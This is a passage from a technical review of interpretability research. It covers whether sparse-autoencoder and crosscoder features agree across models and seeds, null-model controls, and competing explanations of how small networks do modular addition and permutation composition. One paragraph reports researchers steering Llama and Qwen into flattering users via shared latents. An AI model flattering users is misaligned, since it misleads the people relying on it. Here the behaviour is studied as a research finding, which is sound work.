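| SAE trained for both properties | 0.732 | 0.795 |

The crosscoder's consistency disappeared when its encoders were used separately, so the high score with combined encoders was no evidence of agreement. This does not prove that the models lack common features, because training never required the encoders to work separately.

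The universal SAE's scores show that good translation and good consistency don't always occur together. For example, model A's encoder could use one half of the dictionary and model B's encoder the other half. If both halves had suitable directions for both models, each encoder could reconstruct both models' activations, yet the models would never use the same latent. The method that scored well on both properties had an explicit training term for each, and needed matched inputs for only one example in 100.

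The same distinction applies to a recent result with language models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps the activations of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 into a common space and trains one SAE there. The shared SAE preserved 93.8% to 98.8% of the improvement that separate SAEs achieved over replacing the activations with zeros. It also reconstructed activations from OLMo, which it was not trained on. This is strong evidence that one dictionary can serve several models, although zeros are a weak baseline because they do so much damage. It does not establish that a given latent means the same thing in each model, and the paper's examples of matching latents came from a group chosen for high overlap.

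### Testing what matched units do

Two units can fire on the same tokens and still have different effects. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set of tokens they suppress. A neuron that makes a year more likely as the next token and one that makes it less likely could therefore fire in mostly the same contexts. Matching by activity might pair them despite their opposite effects.

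Most of the matching studies did not test for this. Wang and colleagues intervened on Mamba when they traced its induction circuit (covered in a later section), but they matched latents by correlation alone. Gurnee and colleagues intervened on neurons. For example, when they removed one neuron's input to an attention head, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew. This showed what the neuron does in one model, but they did not repeat the intervention on the matching neurons in models trained from other seeds.

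Minder and colleagues tested whether their chat-specific latents affect behaviour. They added these latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the latents that the BatchTopK crosscoder ranked as most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. In the original crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the latents that mattered for behaviour. The test supports the method, but it provides little evidence about separately trained models because the chat model started from the base model's weights.

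Jiralerspong and Bricken came closer to testing agreement between independent models by comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. Without using the crosscoder, they found a direction that makes Llama flatter the user when added to its activations. They expressed this direction in terms of the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it, then combined the same latents' Qwen directions. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user in a very similar way. The shared latents must therefore have related effects in the two models as a group, though the experiment did not test them individually.

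They also tested apparent differences between the models. One latent reserved for Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Over 30 prompts, strengthening this latent had a large effect on Qwen, while strengthening the corresponding direction in Llama, obtained with a separately trained linear map, had almost none. They found a similar latent in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and describe this as a replication in a separate model. But that model is built on Qwen3 8B, so shared ancestry could explain the agreement.

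Even a confirmed difference between models may not reappear when the crosscoder is retrained. Across the original run and two more with new seeds, the latent for the Party's positions appeared every time, but a Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in only two of the three. The models were the same in every run, so a missing match can come from the dictionary instead of the network.

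## Checking whether the method produces the agreement

An analysis method can create apparent agreement between models, as well as apparent differences like those between the retrained crosscoders. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis on one fixed model to measure how much the results vary because of the method alone. They can also analyse an untrained network to see which results appear without training.

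### Retraining a dictionary on one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They then used an algorithm to pair the latents one-to-one across the two SAEs, maximizing the average cosine between paired directions. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.) They did this once with the directions that determine when a latent is active and once with the directions it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7.

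A match with a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to be luck, even though it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 768-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.04.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new SAE, only about 1% of latents would be missing from all eight others (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). The actual share was about 35%, so some latents are much more likely to reappear than others.

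Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, saw the same division in 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose reconstruction direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

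An average rate of 0.75 means that two of these SAEs share about 75% of their latents, so the figure can be compared with the 30% for Llama. The pairing procedure explains little of the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents have the same partner, but each team tried pairing with and without shared partners and got nearly the same matches either way. Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which also compares the directions that activate a latent, may explain some of the gap. Dictionary size probably matters more, because Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added latents. The two studies also used different models and different parts of the network, and no experiment has separated these causes.

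The type of SAE matters too. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same GPT-2 layer:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type of SAE had the lowest variance explained, which is the share of the variation in activations that an SAE reproduces. With more training, the unstable share of the TopK dictionary fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

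### What the unstable latents contain

Individual unstable latents have little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a random set of stable latents from the reconstruction. In a separate test, they removed four times as many unstable latents, to compensate for their lower activity. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. When a language model wrote explanations of the latents, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Typical unstable latents respond to words beginning with "Tro" or "wr", while typical stable ones respond to reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer".

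But the directions of unstable latents, taken as a group, occupy roughly the same subspace (a lower-dimensional region of the activation space) in every run, so these latents are not just noise. The effective number of dimensions was about 59% to 65% of the full space for unstable latents, compared with 80% for stable ones. Subspaces that large would overlap to some extent between runs anyway, so the better evidence is that a subspace calculated from one run's unstable latents fitted another run's unstable latents almost as well as those from its own run.

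Gerasimov and colleagues show how this can happen with an artificial example of 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The SAEs had found the plane but divided it up differently. The researchers do not claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

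A latent can have a clear explanation and still fail to reappear in another SAE. One latent in the Pythia study responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy, but the latent's partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with it and responded to something else.

### Reading agreement across models

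Agreement between models is hard to interpret without knowing how well SAEs trained on the same model agree. Suppose 40% of model A's latents have matches in model B. If 42% have matches in a second SAE trained on model A, the models may hardly differ. If 95% do, the models or their activations probably differ a great deal. Both comparisons need the same matching criterion, such as correlated activity, because cosine similarities between two models' latents mean little until the researcher has aligned the models' activation spaces. Wang and colleagues used retrained SAEs on Pythia as this baseline when they compared Pythia with Mamba.

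Researchers can also search model B only for latents that reappear reliably within model A. A missing match is then better evidence that the models differ.

This control works only if the SAEs start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. They warn that another team's success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depended on the shared seed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report that after 5% of training, one of their SAEs explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its reconstruction directions had barely moved from their random starting positions. Two SAEs with the same starting directions could therefore match because those directions had barely changed in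 either one.

Shared starting directions might also explain a puzzling result in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. At intermediate layers of nine Pythia-70M models, at least 99% of SAE latents matched a latent in another model's SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Yet the models' activation spaces appeared to differ by a random rotation, which should make the directions in their SAEs unrelated. SAEs that started from the same directions would have matching latents despite the rotation. Retraining the SAEs from different seeds would test this explanation.

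### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 tests and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone produces about 50 positive results.

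*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods have a similar weakness, and that researchers should also apply them to null models, networks that lack the mechanism in question. The usual null model has the same architecture as the trained network but random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in several versions:

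- the trained model
- the model before any training
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without its original token vectors
- a control that used the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

They trained SAEs on each version and sampled 100 latents per SAE. A language model explained each latent from examples of its activity, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activate it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance.

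Plausible explanations are therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned, since ten untrained models could all yield latents with good explanations.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. If an input x combines a few active features z through a matrix D, so that x = Dz, then multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are still active, but along new directions, so an SAE can recover them even though the network has learned nothing. Random layers might also add sparse structure themselves. Experiments with small artificial networks gave some support to both possibilities.

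The gap between trained and random models was wider in small models. Earlier work also found that explanation scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. How well these methods distinguish trained from random models therefore depends on the model and the data.

### Measures that do separate trained from random

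Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many different tokens activate a latent. If pᵢ is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token i, the measure is the entropy

H = −(the sum over all tokens i of pᵢ × log pᵢ)

A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers contain more abstract features. It stayed lower in the randomised models. But the control with random token vectors also had high entropy, because its latents did not respond consistently to any token. So high entropy is a sign of abstraction only when the latent also has a good explanation.

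Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs from different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the latents still had good explanations, but the share of stable latents was far lower than in SAEs on the trained GPT-2, which had a large stable group. This is useful evidence that reappearance across seeds captures something that explanation scores don't measure, though it comes from one architecture.

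Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, they required every reconstruction direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma 2 2B, explanations for this restricted SAE scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary one. The two scored 0.73 and 0.72 on a test of editing one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

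These results weaken the case for such scores, but the restriction leaves more room for learning than it seems to. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.55. Ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance than the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better at editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

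### Choosing a null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B null models. If m of the null models score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

With 20 null models, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applied this test to BERT with 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Simple classifiers trained on BERT's activations could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance at every layer, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on the random copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only classifiers trained on BERT's middle layers did better than those trained on the random copies.

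The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the token vectors and survives passing through random layers. Comparison with the null model measures what the trained layers add, which is what matters if the claim is that they compute something.

A different null model can isolate that contribution more precisely. The paper studied where Pythia-160M represents the locations of places by randomising the layers but keeping the trained token vectors. These vectors alone predicted about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the final layers clearly outperformed the null models. A researcher who compared the trained network only with guessing would have credited its layers with knowledge that was mostly in the token vectors.

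A null model can also be random data. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* found that after rotating one model's activations to match another's, the second model's SAE could reconstruct them well, explaining 98% to 99% of their variance in a small test network. But the same SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Most of the successful reconstruction could therefore come from matching these statistics, without any shared features. Rotation also made individual latents fire more similarly across models, which is more specific evidence of shared features, although the correlations remained well below those within one model.

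### Why stability is not validity

Repeating an analysis reveals random error but not bias. A scale that adds two kilograms will give the same wrong weight every time. Similarly, if an SAE's reconstruction directions stayed fixed at the same random values, they would match perfectly across all models, including untrained ones.

Changing the seed does not remove a bias built into the method. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, giving each SAE the correct number of latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in language, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. So different seeds could agree on the common features while missing the rest, and a researcher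 who trusted only stable latents would not notice the missing features.

A circuit can also be stable but incomplete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a system that copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B. It outputs 1 if either component is 1, so the output always equals X. If a researcher disables either component by setting it to 0, the other still gives the right output. A search that always tries to remove B first will therefore report A as the circuit in every model of this kind. An untrained network might well fail the same test, so using one as a control would not reveal the mistake. Forcing each component to 1 in turn while X is 0 would show that both affect the output.

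The two controls therefore answer different questions:

| | Absent from untrained networks | Present in untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| **Recurs on the same model** | Training produces something that the method detects reliably, though the description may be wrong | The input, the architecture or a bias in the method may produce it |
| **Does not recur on the same model** | The individual finding depends on the run, but a broader pattern, such as a subspace, may recur | There is little reason to treat it as a finding about what the model learned |

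Untrained networks help estimate one term of the earlier likelihood ratio, which is how often the method would produce the finding if the claim were false. If none of 100 untrained networks shows the finding, the rate for such networks is probably below 3%. But this rate covers only one way for the claim to be false, since a trained network might use a different mechanism that passes the same test.

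### Using unlike methods on the same model

Researchers can detect a bias in one method by analysing the same network with another that would go wrong for different reasons. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* did this with a small transformer that tracks nested brackets, analysing its weights, training SAEs and running interventions, among other methods. Two of the network's eight attention heads had output weights about as large as those of working heads, so anyone judging by weight size alone would have thought they were important, but disabling them had almost no effect.

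The study also tested attribution patching, which quickly estimates the effect of replacing a component's activation with its average. It multiplies the change in activation by the slope of the model's error at the current activation. This estimate can be badly wrong in a trained network, where the slope is often close to zero. For example, if the error is a² and the current activation a is 0, the slope is 0 and the method predicts no effect, but changing a to 2 raises the error to 4. Across five networks trained from different seeds, the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59.

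Integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the whole path between the two activations, matched the measured effects almost perfectly, but this is not independent confirmation. Agreement between methods is informative only if their results could have differed, and the version used in the study must equal the measured effect mathematically, apart from small numerical errors.

Changing a method's objective can reveal a bias too. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) worried that SAEs may capture the structure of the dataset more than the network's computation. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, they compared an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 with one trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. Both caused about the same loss of accuracy when their output replaced the activations, but the ordinary SAE needed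 69 active latents per token and the other only 28. Much of what the ordinary SAE represented was therefore unnecessary for the predictions. However, the features of the alternative SAE were not robust across seeds, and the later layers could process its output differently from the original activations.

A latent is more credible if it reappears across SAE seeds, if a separately trained classifier finds a similar direction, and if changing the activations along that direction alters the behaviour it is expected to affect. These tests can still share a confound in their inputs, for example if dog fur always appears with a dog's body.

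## Small networks that can be fully reverse-engineered

Interpretability claims about language models are hard to check because nobody knows the true mechanisms inside them. Claims about small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks are easier to check, because researchers can try every possible input and write down procedures that would solve the task. They can then test whether separately trained networks use the same procedure, and whether they have interpreted the networks correctly. Even so, research teams have disagreed about what these networks do.

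### Adding on a circle

The most studied task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because clocks add modulo 12. The network receives two numbers a and b and must give the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p, often a prime such as 59 or 113.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does this. Their explanation, later called the "clock" algorithm, has three steps:

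1. Place each number a on a circle at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 360° × k/p. The whole number k is the circle's frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go around it. The network stores the point's two coordinates, cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa).
2. Add the two angles, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(wₖ(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, where the angle is zero.

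The network uses several circles and adds up their scores. If all circles count equally,

score of c = the sum over all frequencies k of cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

For 10 + 3 modulo 12, two circles give these scores:

| Possible answer c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle with k = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Circle with k = 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.87 | −1 |
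| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The scores for 8 to 12 mirror those for 6 to 2. With the first circle alone, the right answer scores only 0.13 higher than its neighbours, so a little noise could change the result. The second circle puts consecutive numbers 150° apart, which lowers the neighbours' scores and widens the right answer's lead over the next-best answer to 1.

### The clock and the pizza

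In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. They focused on networks that placed the numbers on circles, and found that those with constant attention did not seem to add the angles.

Instead, these networks took the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the answer. Zhong and colleagues called this the "pizza" algorithm because the lines divide the disc into slices. Its score for an answer c is

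|cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| × cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 both equal 1, and the clock algorithm gives that answer a score of 1 both times. The pizza algorithm gives it a score of 0.97 for 7 + 6 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is near the centre.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. Their first measure, "distance irrelevance", is low if the score of the right answer depends mainly on a − b, and high otherwise. It was 0.17 in a typical network with constant attention and 0.85 in one with ordinary attention. A second measure compares how the scores respond to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's. The two responses were 99% similar in the first network and 33% similar in the second. Taking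 a midpoint treats both numbers alike, but adding angles requires multiplying their coordinates, so the response to one number depends on the other.

They also fitted both formulas to the scores that single circles produced in the constant-attention network. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula could have taken 75% as reasonable support for it. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tested artificial scores from pure clock and pizza algorithms, and found that each algorithm's type of function explained 81% of the variance in the other's scores.

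When Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened the attention, networks switched quite sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks seemed to use a mixture. These results cover only networks with clearly circular number vectors, which made up 34% of the successful one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the transformers with two to four layers. In the other networks, the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves, which the study did not analyse in detail.

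### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, you can identify any whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only one number belongs to both sets.

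A prime such as 59 cannot be factored like this, but neurons can do something similar. A neuron that follows a wave of frequency k is active for numbers that are close together on circle k, even if they are far apart in ordinary counting. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an "approximate coset". Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and a few together identify the correct one.

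This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that with m random frequencies, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the lead exceeds a tenth of the maximum score when p = 59, and seven are enough when p = 590. In the experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p, as predicted, in both kinds of transformer and in simpler networks without attention. This is useful evidence because the prediction could have failed. The prediction does not cover networks with a single hidden layer and no learned number vectors, which use all of the roughly p/2 available frequencies.

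McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits may differ in detail, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the two kinds of transformer do not have distinct circuits at all. They start from a neuron's input before the ReLU step, which in the first layer is approximately

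cos(wₖa + φ) + cos(wₖb + ψ)

where φ and ψ shift the two waves. If the shifts are equal, this can be rewritten as

(cos wₖa + cos wₖb) cos φ − (sin wₖa + sin wₖb) sin φ

The numbers a and b now appear only in the two brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint. All neurons of this kind therefore share a two-dimensional disc, whatever their φ. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons depend on four coordinates, which keep the positions of a and b separate and form a torus (the surface of a doughnut).

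The researchers then examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance among neurons of one frequency, and the points formed a disc. The researchers also trained hundreds of new networks. With either kind of attention, neurons usually responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, as expected if their shifts are nearly equal. A topological analysis, which distinguished shapes by counting their holes, gave similar results. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops around an enclosed space. The two kinds of transformer went through almost the same sequence of shapes from layer to layer.

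This is strong evidence against the original claim that the attention step in clock networks adds the angles before the first ReLU. The claim that the two kinds of transformer are the same is less well supported. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves found a large difference between them on Zhong and colleagues' measure of similar responses, although neither that measure nor distance irrelevance told the two kinds apart in every case. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also had an extra term that depended directly on the sum. Counting holes would not detect such differences.

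How a network receives its inputs also seems to matter. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the torus in networks that received the two number vectors side by side instead of added together. Sager and colleagues' networks also received the numbers side by side, and all had a distance irrelevance above 0.97, far from the values the pizza algorithm produces.

### Combining permutations

Modular addition is a special case of a broader task, in which the network receives two actions from a group and must output the single action that has the same effect as doing one after the other. A group is a set of actions in which doing one action after another always gives an action in the set, one action changes nothing, and every action can be undone. The 12 rotations of a clock's hour hand form a group, and so do the 120 ways of reordering five cards.

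Chughtai and colleagues explained their networks with matrix representations, which assign a matrix to each action so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined action. This sense of "representation" is unrelated to a network's representation of an input. For the clock hand, the matrices describe rotations. For cards, the simplest useful representation assigns 1 to reorderings made with an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

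In their account, the network multiplies the matrices for a and b. To score a possible answer c, it multiplies the result by the inverse of c's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which means c is the right answer. For rotations, the sum is 2cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), so the clock score is a special case.

In the network the researchers studied most closely, which combined reorderings of five cards, scores predicted from two matrix representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the actual scores. One represents each reordering as 1 or −1, and the other, the "standard" representation, uses a 4 × 4 matrix. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that matched the product of the 4 × 4 matrices, the network did worse than random guessing.

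Across 50 seeds, networks learned these two matrix representations most often. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to tend toward smaller matrices, but some learned 5 × 5 matrices. Networks also learned the standard 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another 4 × 4 set, for no obvious reason.

### The same networks read another way

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same task and architecture but reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 reorderings of five cards that leave the top card on top. Applying the same further reordering after each of these gives a coset. This subgroup has five cosets, one for each position where the top card can end up.

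Stander and colleagues found neurons that use cosets to check where a card ends up after two reorderings. Suppose a neuron's input from the first reordering is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether the top card moves to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Its input from the second is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which of these positions supplies the new bottom card. The inputs cancel only when the two positions match, which means the top card has moved to the bottom. For example, if both positions are 2, the inputs are 2 and −2.

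ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect those cases. Other neurons check other cards and positions, and together they rule out every wrong answer without needing to multiply matrices.

The researchers trained 128 networks on reorderings of five cards. In 126 of them, removing all neurons that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of one reordering's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signs left it at 100%, as expected if the neurons work by cancellation. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron replace two, lowered the networks' error further, which the matrix account does not predict.

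Stander and colleagues also argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits an explanation based on cosets just as well. For example, the scores should correlate with the sums of diagonal entries even if the network only counts how many cosets a possible answer shares with the right one. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the simple case of 1 and −1.

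### Checking the explanations with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 more networks on five cards and found both patterns in all of them. They explain this with a geometric structure the earlier studies had missed, in which the matrices move a small set of vectors among themselves. With four cards, for instance, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each reordering of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that reorders the corners in the same way.

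A neuron's input depends on where a reordering moves one of these vectors. This input comes from the entries of a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It is also the same for all reorderings that move the vector to the same place, which form a coset, as Stander and colleagues had observed. The structure explains why networks tend to learn one set of 4 × 4 matrices rather than the other. The standard matrices need only five vectors, and so 5² = 25 neurons, while the other matrices need at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons.

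To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each one into a proof that a network is accurate. Trying all 14,400 pairs of reorderings gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A good explanation should provide a guarantee with less computation. Their method has three steps:

1. Build an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in the idealised network.
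3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must also be right.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average was 50.4% because the new explanation guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for the rest. Many of the others did not match the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the required neurons.

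All 100 networks showed both patterns researchers had expected, but the best available explanation covered only about half of the networks. The earlier studies had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. Finding the same patterns in more networks would not have helped researchers choose between the explanations, because each explanation predicts those patterns (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

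Interventions can also appear to support an algorithm that a network isn't using. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, and the results pointed in the same direction. A proof that gives a strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but a weak guarantee may only mean that the calculation was too pessimistic, so the coset account could still be partly right.

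### Agreement depends on the level of description

Networks can solve a task in the same way but differ in how many neurons they use. Sager and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31 with many learning rules, the procedures that adjust the weights. Every network that learned to add pairs of numbers it hadn't seen in training used the same kind of circular computation. But networks trained with a standard learning rule effectively used about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, compared with 254 when the researchers equalised the size of the learning signal that each neuron received.

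The activations of networks trained from different seeds had a CKA of only 0.57, even with the same learning rule and data. From that score alone, a researcher might have concluded that the networks solve the task differently.

The choice of frequencies also depends partly on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in simplified two-layer networks, the frequency that comes to dominate each neuron during training is the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights. The random seed therefore determines each neuron's frequency, but a researcher could in principle predict it from the starting weights. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a neuron trained alone need not end up with a single frequency.

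*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory to finite groups in general. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds that a simplified network learns a group's matrix representations one at a time, in an order that depends on the input encoding.

For modular addition, the answer to "do the networks agree?" changes with the description:

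| Description | Do networks agree? | What it predicts about a new network |
|---|---|---|
| It adds correctly | Yes, because researchers study successful networks | Nothing about its insides |
| It combines several waves | Mostly | Roughly how many frequencies it needs |
| It uses the clock or the pizza | Disputed, and partly dependent on design | Which pairs of numbers get weaker scores |
| It uses particular frequencies | Often not | Which waves its answers depend on |
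| Particular neurons do the work | No | Which neurons a researcher can safely remove |

A general enough description will fit every network that solves the task, so agreement between networks is informative only if a network could have solved the task without fitting the description. The right level of detail also depends on the purpose. Which neurons a network uses matters for editing or monitoring that particular network, but not for finding out whether networks tend to solve a problem with waves.

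### How far the results carry over to large models

Some findings hold in slightly more realistic settings. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a model trained on a richer arithmetic task and found a neuron whose inputs almost perfectly matched the known pattern for modular addition. Sager and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters and found that 24% of its feedforward units were nearly unused under one training method. Adjusting how training shrinks each unit's weights reduced this to 1.3%. The number of units in a circuit can therefore depend on the training method in language models too.

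Nobody can list every input to a language model or every way it might complete a sentence. Stander and colleagues report that their work was difficult even though they could test all the inputs, use well-developed mathematics and study a small network. The proofs of Wu and colleagues also depended on a task with exact answers.

Toy networks trained on the same data to near-perfect accuracy can still differ in their internal details, but this doesn't establish how often large models differ. Large models might vary less, because one set of weights has to handle many tasks, as Huh and colleagues argued. They might instead vary more, because they have room for several mechanisms at once, and researchers have found more than one circuit for the same behaviour in language models.

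The risk of misreading a network probably applies to larger models too. Two teams explained networks with 128 hidden neurons in incompatible ways, although each had evidence from many seeds. Researchers studying larger models can use some of the checks that exposed this problem. They can fit a rival mechanism to the same activations, as Zhong and colleagues did with two formulas. They can also generate artificial data from each mechanism to test whether their measure distinguishes between the mechanisms, as Sager and colleagues did.

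## Circuits compared across language models

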